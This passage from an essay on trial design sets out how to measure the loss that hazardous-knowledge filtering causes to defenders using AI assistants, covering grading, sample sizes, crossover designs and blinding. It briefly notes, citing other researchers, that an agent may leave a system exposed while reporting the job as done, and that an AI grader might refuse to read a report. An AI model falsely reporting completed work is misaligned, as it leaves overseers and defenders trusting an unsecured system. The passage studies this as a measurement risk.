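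The rubric should therefore name a few critical errors in advance, such as advising a step that leaves the intruder in place. An acceptable report might need at least seven correct findings and no critical errors. The team can then measure the time to an acceptable report, counting B and C as unfinished at two hours, so that a fast wrong answer earns no credit for speed. This measure is useful to anyone who needs a single number, but it hides partial progress, as Active Site's pass-or-fail outcome does. The three separate scores should therefore remain the main result.

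The organisers also have to be sure the answer key is correct. If they stage the break-in themselves, they know what happened. A task based on a real incident is more realistic, but its key depends on the quality of the original investigation, and an analyst may notice something the investigators missed. When a grader finds a correct claim that isn't in the key, the organisers should add it and rescore every report on that task.

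### Do the graders agree?

Two experts can score the same report differently. Random differences make a real loss harder to detect, but averaging two graders' scores reduces their effect. A consistent preference, such as giving higher marks for confident prose, is worse because it could favour one assistant however many reports the graders read, even if they don't know which assistant each analyst used.

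Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Campbell and colleagues provide a simple example. They used a program that searched for typical phrases to detect refusals, then had three people check 200 responses by hand. The program counted 50% as refusals, and the majority of the human graders counted 35%. They agreed on 80% of the responses, but two graders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 50%, since

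0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.65 = 0.50.

Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the most there could have been:

(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Agreement among the three people was 0.80 on a similar measure. The program overcounted refusals even though they are fairly easy to identify, so Campbell and colleagues treat their published refusal rates as upper limits. Agreement on whether a containment plan is adequate will almost certainly be lower.

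The organisers should use a few dozen practice reports to calculate kappa, a measure of agreement between graders, for each rubric item, and rewrite the items on which graders disagree. Graders should have little trouble agreeing on "Names the account the intruder used". They will probably disagree on "Recommends a suitable response", which the organisers could replace with two or three specific steps that the report either includes or doesn't.

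AI graders are cheap and consistent. Three of them reached consensus on about 96% of the answers they judged for Marshall and colleagues, but they were judging only whether an answer had the requested substance. Grading a core task requires the hazardous knowledge. An AI grader might refuse to read the report, or it might lack the knowledge filtered out of the assistant and accept the assistant's mistakes. Graders that agree could all be wrong in the same way. Human specialists should score the core tasks, and AI graders could help with the unrelated ones once their scores have been checked against human scores.

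### Tasks that agents do almost alone

Some defensive work now takes little human effort. Anthropic reports that Claude placed 10th of 28 teams in an eight-hour qualifier in February 2025 for a regional competition in the same student series that Campbell and colleagues studied. Agents have improved a great deal since then. In *ABC-Bench*, every model tested outscored the median human on biology tasks that included programming a laboratory robot.

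When an agent does the whole task, the organisers can measure much of the loss without recruiting anyone. They can run agents built on the filtered assistant and its counterpart hundreds of times each and score the results with the same rubric. Professionals' time is much more expensive, so the organisers should save it for tasks where people still affect the result.

One such task is checking the agent's work. Suppose the filtered agent makes a critical error in 30% of its reports and the unfiltered one in 10%. If reviewers catch half of each agent's errors, the rates fall to 15% and 5%, and the loss from filtering shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10. But reviewers may be worse at catching the filtered agent's errors, which are likely to concern unfamiliar techniques. To test this, the trial could give each analyst finished reports from one of the agents and ask her to approve or correct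 them.

Agents also change the effects of refusals and missing knowledge. Campbell and colleagues point out that an agent can't rephrase a refused request as a person would, and may leave a system exposed while reporting that the job is done. Missing knowledge leaves no refusal in the log, so the team should save the agent's full record of each task so that specialists can trace a bad conclusion back to the first mistake.

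The amount of work defenders delegate to agents will affect the everyday loss as much as the mix of bands does. The organisers should ask about delegation when they collect the everyday shares, and include both delegated and shared tasks in every band. Delegation habits are changing quickly, so the organisers should repeat the questions when the trial ends and recalculate the average if the answers differ.

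## How many people and tasks are needed?

A well-designed trial can still be too small to answer its question, as Active Site's trial of novices was. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish the three core tasks. With about 75 people in each arm, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large, known as 90% power. Only about 6% of participants finished. At that rate, the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect one of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would mean that AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, so the trial would have missed a near-doubling almost two times in three.

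The team took its expected success rates from pilot simulations. In the internet arm, it expected 53% to succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. But it expected 58.5% to succeed at molecular cloning and 42% at virus production, and only 18% and 12% did. Because the main outcome required success in all three tasks, these two errors compounded. In a survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) predicted lower rates for the two arms, 12% and 27%, but these were still too high. By the usual formula, those rates would have required about 115 people per arm. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12.4% with 90% power would have required about 440.

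Yes-or-no outcomes need large samples. Detecting even a serious increase in critical errors, from 10% of reports to 15%, would take about 680 people per arm for 80% power. Trials with defenders can avoid much of this problem by measuring times and partial scores.

Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, since small ones estimate success rates imprecisely. If two of ten people succeed in a pilot, the true rate could be from about 6% to 51%. The organisers can also check their assumptions partway through the trial. For example, after the first 30 people, a statistician could calculate how much task times vary across both arms combined, without learning who was in which arm, and adjust the sample size. Active Site couldn't have done this because it randomized all 153 participants in a single batch.

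### Two groups with one task each

In the simplest design, each person does one task with one of the two assistants. Suppose the organisers want to detect a 15% slowdown, which is roughly what would happen if filtering removed a third of the help that Copilot gave Microsoft's IT administrators. On a logarithmic scale, a 15% slowdown is ln(1.15), or about 0.14. If *s* is the standard deviation of the log times and *d* is the slowdown on the same scale, then

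people per arm = 2 × *s*² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real loss, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, a common target. With *s* = 0.6, the trial needs about 290 people per arm, or 580 in all. Its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect it would usually detect, is then a 15% slowdown.

This arithmetic is illustrative, because nobody has measured how much task times vary among defenders using either assistant. Becker and colleagues' first trial with software developers implies the spread of 0.6 used here. Nadgir and colleagues' results imply a spread of only about 0.3, which would reduce the requirement to 73 people per arm. But the 0.3 estimate leaves out differences between people and between tasks, which a trial with one task per person can't remove, so 290 per arm is safer.

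A trial that measures accuracy needs a sample of similar size. Suppose people with the unfiltered assistant average 80 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 35% of the average, as on Bono and Xu's sign-in question. Detecting a loss of six points would then take about 340 people per arm.

### When each person uses both assistants

Vetted defenders are scarce, so the trial should learn more from each one. In a crossover design, every participant works with both assistants, in random order and on different tasks. A fast analyst is fast with both, so her speed cancels out of the comparison. The variance of the estimated loss is then approximately

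Var = (2*s*²/*k* + *p*²)/*N* + *t*²/*J*,

where

- *N* is the number of people;
- *k* is the number of tasks each person does with each assistant;
- *J* is the number of different tasks in the trial;
- *s* is the spread of log times that remains after allowing for differences between people and between tasks;
- *p* is the spread of the loss from person to person; and
- *t* is the spread of the loss from task to task.

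Suppose *s* is 0.5, *k* is 4, *p* is 0.1, *t* is 0.2 and *J* is 32. Each person does eight of the 32 tasks, four with each assistant. The part in brackets is 0.135, and the part that depends on the number of tasks is 0.04/32, or 0.00125. To detect a 15% slowdown with 80% power, the standard error (the square root of the variance) can be at most 0.14/2.8, or about 0.05, so the variance can be at most about 0.00249. Subtracting the 0.00125 leaves 0.00124 , so the trial needs 0.135/0.00124, or about 109, people.

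The crossover therefore needs 109 people instead of 580. They do more tasks in total, 872 instead of 580, but asking each defender to do eight tasks is probably easier than recruiting five times as many defenders. In the Active Site trial, 25 of 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. At that rate, the organisers would need to recruit about 130 people to end up with 109.

The value of 0.5 for *s* lies between the two published figures. With an *s* of 0.3 the trial would need 45 people, and with 0.6 it would need 154. There seem to be no published estimates of *p* or *t* for this kind of comparison. With a *t* of 0.2 and an average slowdown of 15%, the effect on about two-thirds of tasks would range from 6% faster to 40% slower.

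Confidence intervals from very small trials are wider still, because the standard error is itself a rough estimate. Nadgir and colleagues had only five people, so their 95% interval extends about 2.9 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. With 109 people, the difference is negligible.

### Why extra people can't replace extra tasks

Adding people doesn't reduce the last part of the formula, *t*²/*J*. If the trial has only eight tasks, no number of people will let it detect a slowdown of less than about 22% with 80% power. The other values in this table are the same as before:

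| Different tasks | People needed to detect a 15% slowdown | Smallest detectable slowdown with unlimited people |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No number is enough | 22% |
| 16 | No number is enough | Just over 15% |
| 32 | 109 | 10% |
| 64 | 73 | 7% |
| 100 | 65 | 6% |

The limit exists because the tasks are a sample too. Suppose three of eight malware tasks happen to involve a technique that the filter removed completely. With a thousand analysts, the trial would measure the loss on those eight tasks very precisely, but the result would still poorly predict the loss on other malware. The simple two-group design has the same limit if its participants share a small set of tasks.

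The organisers could avoid the limit by making claims only about the tasks they used. The last part of the formula then disappears, and 55 people are enough. But a developer deciding whether to filter wants to know about next year's malware, which won't be among those tasks.

The most important unknown is therefore *t*, which could easily be larger than 0.2 because filtering may leave an assistant's answer intact on one task and ruin it on the next. If *t* is 0.4, the trial needs at least 65 different tasks to detect a 15% slowdown, no matter how many people take part. Nadgir and colleagues allowed for some papers being harder to reproduce than others, but they say their sample was too small to seriously examine whether the agent helped more with some papers than with others.

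The organisers could estimate *t* roughly and cheaply before recruiting anyone by running AI agents built on the two models many times on each candidate task. If the gap between the agents' scores varies widely from task to task, the loss to people probably will too, and the organisers should write more tasks. This estimate would only be a start, because the agents' scores don't measure how well people would make up for the missing knowledge.

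### Can a trial show that the loss is small?

A developer who wants evidence that filtering hinders defenders very little needs more than a trial that finds no significant loss. Suppose the 109-person crossover estimates a 5% slowdown. The 95% interval would then run from 5% faster to 16% slower, which doesn't establish a loss but leaves a considerable one possible.

To show that the loss is small, the organisers need a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether one condition is worse than another by no more than a margin fixed in advance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends considering equivalence tests, which are closely related, when researchers expect little or no effect. It also says researchers should state in the abstract which kind of trial they ran.

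Suppose the margin is a 10% slowdown. The trial succeeds if the whole 95% interval lies below 10%. For a 90% chance of success when the true loss is zero, the standard error can be at most

ln(1.10) / (1.96 + 1.28) = 0.0294,

which means a variance of about 0.00086. With 32 tasks, the tasks alone contribute 0.00125, so success at that rate is impossible however many people take part. With 100 tasks they contribute 0.0004, and the trial needs about 291 people.

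That calculation assumes that the true loss is zero, which is optimistic for tasks that need the removed knowledge. If the loss is 3%, which is well within the margin, the same 100 tasks would require almost 12,000 people. With 200 tasks, about 640 people would be enough. Organisers who expect a small loss should therefore choose a wider margin or write many more tasks. Whoever sets the margin should explain why defenders could tolerate a loss of that size, because almost any filter would pass if the margin were wide enough.

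A claim that filtering is harmless should cover speed, accuracy and completeness, so the tests of all three must succeed. If each test has a 90% chance of success and the results are independent, all three will succeed only 73% of the time. Raising the overall chance to 90% would require a 96.5% chance for each test, and the speed test alone would then need about 570 people in the 100-task design.

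### When ordinary work hides the loss

If filtering makes core tasks take 30% longer, and those tasks take up 5% of a defender's working time, her work as a whole takes only 1.5% longer. That is still an extra 36 minutes in a 40-hour week, all spent on the work that most needs expert help.

If a trial used only core tasks, the two-group design would need about 82 people per arm to detect the 30% slowdown. If it sampled everyday work and looked for the 1.5% average, it would need about 25,500 per arm. The ratio is

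(ln 1.30 / ln 1.015)² ≈ 310,

because the required sample grows with the square of the reduction in the effect. The crossover in the earlier example would need more than 1,400 different tasks before any number of people could detect the average.

Including extra core tasks makes the loss on them measurable, but weighting the results doesn't make the everyday figure precise. Suppose core, adjacent and unrelated tasks take up 5%, 25% and 70% of working time, and the trial measures the percentage slowdown in each band with a standard error of five points. The standard error of the weighted average is

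√((0.05 × 5)² + (0.25 × 5)² + (0.70 × 5)²) ≈ 3.7 points,

so the 95% interval extends about 7 points either side of the estimate. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the unrelated tasks, where nobody expects a loss.

If earlier tests have shown that the two models are practically equal on unrelated subjects, the organisers could set the loss in that band to zero. This would narrow the interval to about 2.5 points either side. The assumption is reasonable, but it affects the result so much that the organisers should publish the result both with and without it.

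### Carryover from one assistant to the other

In a crossover trial, unlike one with separate groups, what a person learns with one assistant may affect her work with the other. An analyst who learns from the unfiltered assistant how malware hides in memory will remember it when she switches to the filtered one, which makes the loss look smaller. If she instead starts with the filtered assistant and learns something false about the technique from it, she may repeat that mistake with the unfiltered one.

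If half the participants use the unfiltered assistant first, and what they learn from it cuts their loss on later tasks with the filtered assistant by a quarter, the average measured loss falls by an eighth. A true slowdown of 15% would then be measured as about 13%. This bias is modest, but recruiting more people would not reduce it.

Random task order balances fatigue and general practice between the assistants, which is why Nadgir and colleagues randomized the order for each person. It doesn't remove carryover, so a filtering-loss trial should also avoid giving anyone two tasks that depend on the same removed technique. This should be feasible with 32 tasks and eight per person, though the organisers will need to plan the assignments carefully.

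*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends checking whether learning or task order affects the results. One simple check uses only the first half of each person's work, before they switch assistants. This compares separate groups of people, so differences in their general speed no longer cancel out. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, the check needs four to five times as many people for the same precision. In a trial of 109 people, it could reveal severe carryover, but failing to find carryover would be only weak evidence against it.

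### Several outcomes and subgroups

Testing more outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose filtering had no effect and speed, accuracy and completeness were each tested at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 14%. Testing each outcome separately in all three task bands would raise that chance to about 37%.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with three outcomes, each p-value has to be below 1.7%. In the two-group design, this raises the requirement from 290 people per arm to 386. In the 32-task crossover, it doubles the requirement from 109 people to about 220. The increase is larger there because adding people doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the tasks, so the remaining variance has to shrink more to meet the stricter threshold.

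Researchers disagree about whether to correct for multiple comparisons. Hong and colleagues didn't correct for their individual laboratory tasks, reasoning that each measured a distinct skill. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring harmful uplift, warns that strict corrections can hide real risks and recommends publishing both corrected and uncorrected results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* favors a single main outcome, or a combined score with weights fixed beforehand.

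Whether a filtering-loss trial should correct for testing three outcomes depends on the claim. A claim that filtering harms defenders on at least one of the three needs a correction, because each test could produce a false positive. A developer that has already said it will act only on accuracy doesn't need to correct for the other two outcomes. In either case, the three scores should be kept separate.

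*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that testing whether an effect differs between subgroups takes about four times the sample needed to detect the effect itself. This is because an estimate from half the sample has twice the variance of one from the full sample, and the difference between two such estimates has four times the variance.

The number of people a crossover trial needs depends on what the organisers compare. If junior and senior analysts do the same 32 tasks, most of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks cancels out, and the trial could detect a 15% difference between their slowdowns with about 220 people. If the organisers instead compare 16 core tasks with 16 adjacent ones, that uncertainty doesn't cancel out because the two sets contain different tasks. The trial then couldn't detect a difference of less than about 22%, however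 many people took part.

### How strict should the threshold be?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. It gives three reasons: the field is young, researchers can analyse their data in many ways, and early false positives could set bad precedents. It allows looser thresholds for direct replications and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. It also recommends that researchers say how strong the evidence is, using labels like "suggestive" or "strong", instead of simply calling a result significant. Nobody has yet tested whether following this framework improves research.

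*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that studies of harmful uplift keep the 0.05 significance threshold and raise statistical power to at least 95%, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

Here is what the choices would mean for detecting a 15% slowdown:

| Rule | Two groups, people per arm | Crossover with 32 tasks | Crossover with 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
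| 0.05 threshold, 80% power | 290 | 109 | 73 |
| 0.05 divided among three outcomes, 80% power | 386 | 220 | 109 |
| 0.05 threshold, 95% power | 479 | 534 | 154 |
| 0.005 threshold, 80% power | 491 | 622 | 161 |

The two proposals are based on different views of which mistake is worse, but they require trials of almost the same size. Under both, adding tasks greatly reduces the number of people needed. With the 0.005 threshold, 32 more tasks would mean recruiting about 460 fewer people.

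For a filtering-loss trial, I would match the threshold to the decision rather than adopt either proposal outright, because both kinds of mistake are harmful. A false alarm might lead a developer to put hazardous documents back into a public model, which would help attackers. If the trial missed a real loss, defenders would keep working with a worse assistant without anyone knowing. Evidence that meets the 0.05 threshold justifies a small, reversible step, such as giving trusted users a library of the removed documents. Restoring those documents to a model that anyone can download is irreversible, so it should require the stricter threshold and preferably a second trial.

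*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate exists. If log times have a standard deviation of 0.6, that means a slowdown of 20% to 27%. A trial sized to detect that effect would often miss a 15% slowdown, so the organisers should base the sample size on the smallest slowdown that would change a decision.

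### Should the trial test a hypothesis at all?

Romero-Severson and colleagues think people vary too much for uplift studies to test hypotheses, so they would reject most of this arithmetic. They would give as much weight to observations of where people make mistakes and how they use the AI as to the numbers. They also argue that a single verdict isn't necessary because nobody currently uses uplift studies to make yes-or-no decisions.

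Their concern about variation is partly right. When the loss differs greatly from task to task, an average can be imprecise and misleading, and describing the worst cases may be more useful. But variation is also the reason to calculate a sample size. Without that calculation, a reader can't tell whether a difference between two small groups comes from the assistants or from the people who happened to be in each group.

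The argument about decisions is weaker for filtering, because a developer either removes a set of documents before training or leaves them in, and can't easily reverse that choice once the model is trained.

Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a rule for the size of a descriptive study. The number of people in the group using AI should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, they suggest at least 100 people, so that the study can catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. They accept that larger studies are better, other things being equal. With one attempt each, 100 people have a 63% chance of producing at least one such success, and a 95% chance would take 299 people.

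Looking for rare events is useful in studies of defenders as well as attackers. In the 109-person crossover, people would complete 436 tasks with the filtered assistant. If it led them into disastrous mistakes on 1% of tasks, and those mistakes were independent, the trial would have about a 99% chance of recording at least one. The same trial can therefore test the average effect and document rare failures in detail. Screen recordings and chat logs would supply most of that detail without slowing anyone down, whereas asking people to explain their thinking as they work might change how long the tasks take.

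Description is easiest to justify when the organisers can recruit very few people. With 20 defenders and 32 tasks, the minimum detectable slowdown is about 28%. If the true slowdown is 15%, the trial has only a 35% chance of a significant result, and any significant estimate would be too high, at 19% or more.

Drawing on interviews with people who have run uplift studies, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting AI evaluations in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They accept that cost often limits sample size and that small studies can still be informative, but they ask researchers to state clearly what a study does and doesn't have the power to show. Researchers who test 20 defenders would therefore publish the estimate with its full interval, describe the mistakes in detail, and not claim that filtering is harmless.

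## Can participants and graders be kept from knowing which assistant was used?

Blinding, which means keeping people from knowing which assistant was used, can be almost complete for graders and analysts but only partial for participants. Without it, a trial's results reflect people's beliefs about filtering as well as its effects.

A participant without an AI assistant knows she has none, and Hong and colleagues considered it infeasible to hide this from their novices. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also saw little hope of blinding, because working with AI is an open conversation at the centre of the task. But almost all of those practitioners' studies compared people who had AI with people who didn't. When every participant has an assistant, the organisers can put the filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart behind the same interface, under one neutral name,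 so that the interface doesn't reveal which one a participant has.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving people without AI a placeholder interface with the same layout and the AI features switched off. This keeps the benefit of a well-designed screen from being counted as a benefit of AI, but participants can still tell whether they have AI. In a trial with a no-AI arm, the comparison between the two assistants is therefore more trustworthy than any comparison with that arm.

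### What gives the filtered assistant away

Participants may still work out which assistant they have from how it behaves. The organisers can safely remove a clue only if this doesn't change the help the assistant gives.

| Clue | Can the organisers mask it? | Would masking change the treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Model name or version | Yes, with one neutral name | No |
| The assistant's account of its own training | Mostly, by telling both models not to discuss it | Hardly |
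| Response time | Yes, by holding back answers so that delays match | No, if the delays are short |
| Notice of a switch to another model | Yes, by hiding it | Yes, because the notice warns the user to take care |
| Refusals | Only their wording | Yes, if the organisers add or remove any |
| Vague or wrong answers | No | Yes, because these are what the trial is studying |

A matched pair of models should answer at about the same speed because they are the same size, so speed should reveal little about which one is in use. It could reveal more if one arm also searches a library of documents, since the search takes time, and the answers may also cite what it found. Giving both arms the same delay would hide the difference in speed, but it would also hide some of the time users lose to the search, so the organisers should record the true search time and report it separately.

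Only commercial fallback systems show switch notices, so a trial of a matched pair of assistants doesn't need them. If the organisers test a fallback system anyway, they should keep the notice and accept that participants will see it.

Refusals are harder to deal with. Both assistants should decline in the same words so that the phrasing doesn't reveal which one was used, but one may still decline more often. Adding false refusals to the unfiltered assistant would equalize the refusal rates, but it would also make that assistant worse, so the trial would understate the loss.

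### How do expectations change the result?

Suppose an analyst dislikes AI safeguards. When the assistant declines one request, she decides that she has the "crippled" version and gives up on a task she could have finished. Her unfinished task then counts as evidence against filtering, although the model may have contained all the information she needed.

A few people like her can make filtering appear to cause a loss when it has no effect. Suppose everyone would finish a task in 70 minutes with either assistant, but one person in ten in the filtered arm gives up. If the team counts those people at the two-hour limit, the filtered arm averages 75 minutes and appears five minutes slower.

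Expectations can also hide a real loss. An analyst who suspects that her assistant is weak may check its answers more carefully than she would at work, and catch mistakes she would normally miss. One who supports filtering may work harder to show that it does no harm. When participants behave as they think the researchers want them to, this is called a demand effect. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their trial, where the participants were also co-authors, and they published the session logs so that outsiders could check how people had worked. Readers can use the logs to spot a participant who hardly tried, but not to find out what she would have done without her expectations.

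Expectations also change during a trial. Between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, people in the internet arm grew more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people who had AI began to see it as less helpful. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, which is mildly reassuring, though people may not notice or admit that they have stopped trying.

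*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring effort directly by logging active and idle time, the number of questions participants ask the AI, and the number of revisions. In a filtering trial, these logs would show whether people in the filtered arm stopped working soon after a refusal. The organisers should also ask participants about their attitudes to safeguards before randomization. If the measured loss comes mostly from people who already disliked safeguards, their expectations are a likely cause.

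Paskov and colleagues point out that participants' expectations may be a distortion to remove or a natural part of using AI, depending on the study's purpose. A developer that wants to know how much the missing documents matter needs a blinded comparison. A hospital choosing a product openly sold as filtered may care more about how staff behave when they know it is filtered.

One trial could address both questions by telling a random half of its participants the truth about their assistant and telling the others nothing. If filtering delays the informed participants by 14 minutes and the others by ten, knowing adds four minutes. Researchers wouldn't have to lie to anyone, but estimating that difference precisely would take far more participants than estimating the loss itself, so this is better as a small addition than as the main design.

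### Asking participants to guess

The usual check on blinding, borrowed from drug trials, is to ask participants which condition they think they were in and let them answer "don't know". Bang's blinding index, named after the statistician Heejung Bang, summarises the answers separately for each arm:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone in the arm who was asked.

An index of 1 means that everyone guessed correctly, and −1 that everyone guessed wrongly. Zero is what random guessing would produce on average. Here is an invented example with 50 people in each arm:

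| Arm | Guessed filtered | Guessed unfiltered | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 25 | 15 | 10 | (25 − 15) / 50 = 0.20 |
| Unfiltered | 12 | 28 | 10 | (28 − 12) / 50 = 0.32 |

Both figures are positive, so people in each arm were right more often than wrong. They need to be read together because, if the filtered arm had scored −0.20 instead, most people in both arms would have guessed that they had the unfiltered assistant. That would suggest they were optimistic, not that they had detected which assistant they were using. The index is also imprecise in a trial of this size. The 95% interval around the filtered arm's 0.20 runs from about −0.04 to 0.44, so the blinding may have held well or failed badly.

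In a crossover trial, the best time to ask participants which assistant they think they are using is just before they switch. After the switch they can compare the two, which makes guessing much easier.

A correct guess doesn't prove that the blinding failed. If the filtered assistant keeps giving poor answers about malware, a good analyst will conclude that it lacks knowledge, and she will be right because the filtering had an effect. Drug trials have the same problem, since patients who recover tend to guess that they got the drug.

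Comparing guesses across tasks can help show why participants guess correctly. The assistants should perform equally well on unrelated tasks, such as repairing a script that renames files. If participants guess correctly after doing only those tasks, the interface or the writing is probably revealing which assistant they have. If they guess correctly only after tasks that need the removed knowledge, they have more likely noticed that it is missing. Asking participants to guess may prompt them to look for clues, so the organisers should ask only a random few early on, and ask for their reasons as well.

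Correcting the results by analysing only the people who guessed wrongly which assistant they had would be a mistake. Many people in the filtered arm guessed wrongly because the assistant happened to work well for them, so the analysis would remove much of the measured loss. A blinding index near zero can also be a bad sign. If people with the filtered assistant make many more errors and still can't tell which assistant they have, they are trusting answers they should have doubted.

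### Blinding graders and analysts

Active Site's trial is a good model because the team hid which arm each participant was in from everyone who judged or analysed the work. Each participant had a pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", for everyday use in the laboratory and a secret code, such as WZQZ, used only for handing in samples. The arms worked in separate spaces, so anyone who saw Wise Wolf at work might have been able to tell her arm, but couldn't connect her to a sample.

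Two coordinators who knew which arm each participant was in collected and delivered the samples, but had no part in designing the trial, judging the results or analysing the data. The team then grouped samples from both arms into batches, so that a sample's arrival time did not reveal its arm. The statisticians finished their analysis plan and code before the unmasking. A separate committee of three, also blinded, decided who had attended enough sessions to count as having completed the trial.

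A filtering trial can use nearly all of this for written work. Software would give each report a random code, strip out names, editing times and other hidden file data, and shuffle the reports before sending them to graders. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends graders who have no other role in the study. A grader who had answered participants' technical questions, for instance, might read a report and recognise a complaint that a participant had made about the assistant.

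But a report can reveal its origin in ways that a tube of cells can't. Analysts paste in sentences from the assistant, and models have recognisable habits of wording and layout. Reports written without AI are a bigger problem, because they will probably look different from all the others. Two matched assistants should write alike, since they share their later tuning, but they may make different mistakes. If the filtered assistant keeps inventing the same file, a grader who has seen that file in several reports will soon suspect that they all came from one assistant.

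A form with fixed fields would remove much of a report's style. The analyst would enter the account the intruder used, the infected machines and the recommended first step, each in a few words. The organisers could also have an AI model rewrite every report in the same plain style, but it might correct an error or turn a vague claim into a firm one, so someone would have to check each rewrite against the original.

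Grading each claim separately is safer. The team would collect every distinct claim from the reports on a task, and experts would mark each one right or wrong once, without seeing who had made it. Software would then apply each mark to every report containing that claim. The invented file would be marked wrong wherever it appeared, and good writing would not raise an analyst's score. This works for accuracy and completeness, although someone still has to decide when two differently worded claims are the same. Judging whether a containment plan makes sense as a whole still requires reading the full report.

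Graders should also guess which assistant was used, but only after they have submitted their scores. High agreement between graders isn't evidence that they were blinded, because two graders who both recognise the filtered assistant may mark it down in the same way.

The analysts should receive the data with the arms labelled X and Y, and finish their code before anyone tells them which is which. They may still guess if arm X is slower on every difficult task, so the code and the rules for excluding data have to be fixed before they compare the arms. The refusal logs and chat records should stay in a separate file until the main analysis is finished, because they could identify the arms.

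### Other AI tools and talkative colleagues

Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination (the use of forbidden AI) from spillover, in which one arm affects another through conversation or shared methods. One of their experts expects cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. By contrast, an analyst may already have another chatbot open at work.

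These interviews are useful but limited evidence. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025, most of them in the United States and only one at an AI company. The interviews describe problems that practitioners have met but do not measure how common those problems are. The researchers classify expectation effects and interference (their term for contamination and spillover together) as old problems whose standard remedies are inadequate in studies of language models. RAND, a US research institute, published an earlier version of the study as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), in a series whose papers may not have been peer reviewed.

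Even moderate cheating weakens a trial. Suppose filtering would add ten minutes to each task, but people in the filtered arm use another chatbot on a fifth of their tasks and lose no time on those. The measured loss falls to eight minutes per task, and a trial with two separate groups would need about 56% more people to detect it.

The experts' remedies for interference fall into a few groups:

- **Block access.** Participants work on restricted laptops, on a network that blocks other AI services.
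- **Watch for use.** The team monitors what people do and removes those who break the rules.
- **Offer an amnesty.** After the trial, participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.
- **Keep people apart.** The arms work at different times, or the organisers recruit from many places.
- **Reward compliance.** Payment gives people a reason to follow the rules.

Blocking and the amnesty both suit a filtering trial. Phones need blocking too, since a participant can photograph her screen and ask another model about it. The organisers should count attempts to open blocked sites, because a higher count in the filtered arm would suggest what those participants felt they lacked. The amnesty needs a firm promise that employers won't see the answers, or few analysts will admit to anything.

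Removing people who break the rules might make the loss disappear, because analysts are most likely to open another chatbot when a task is going badly, and removing them would leave the filtered arm with the easier cases. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping everyone in the arm they were assigned to for the main result, then separately estimating the effect among people who followed the rules. In the example, that second estimate would be the eight minutes divided by the 80% of tasks done properly, which recovers the original ten minutes. This works only if the tasks on which people cheated were typical. If they were the hardest ones, no calculation fully recovers the loss, so it is more important to prevent cheating than to correct for it afterward.

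Paskov and colleagues mention in a footnote that paying for good results makes people try as hard as they would at work but also gives them a reason to cheat. Active Site paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. A filtering trial could do the same and rely on professional pride to motivate participants, which seems reasonable with people who do this work for a living.

Vetted defenders tend to come in teams, so participants may discuss their tasks with each other. An analyst who has finished a task may tell a colleague where the program was hidden. If she also mentions how much her assistant knew about it, the two will quickly work out that they have different models. Giving colleagues different tasks stops them from passing on answers but not from comparing assistants.

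Assigning whole teams to the same arm would deal with both problems but require more participants, because teammates resemble each other and each additional one provides less new information. With five people per team and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' results, a trial with two separate groups would need 40% more people. In a crossover, it may be enough for teammates to switch assistants on the same day and agree not to discuss the tasks until everyone has finished.

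In a crossover, participants carry trust as well as knowledge from one assistant to the other. If the filtered assistant has badly misled someone, they may doubt correct answers from the unfiltered one, which would make the loss look smaller. Participants who have just used the unfiltered assistant may be impatient with the filtered one, which would make the loss look larger. Results from the first half of each participant's work are free of both effects.

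Paskov and colleagues' experts describe a general trade-off between short, controlled studies, which limit contamination and spillover, and long, realistic ones, which are more prone to both. Eight tasks of up to two hours each would fit into a few supervised days, which is probably short enough to prevent most outside help.

### Consent when the assistant is hidden

Researchers can withhold which assistant participants have without deceiving them. Patients in drug trials agree to take either the drug or a placebo without knowing which. A defender can likewise agree to use one of two assistants, or both in an unknown order, and to learn the details afterwards. Telling her that she has an ordinary commercial assistant when she has a filtered one would be deception, but blinding doesn't require this.

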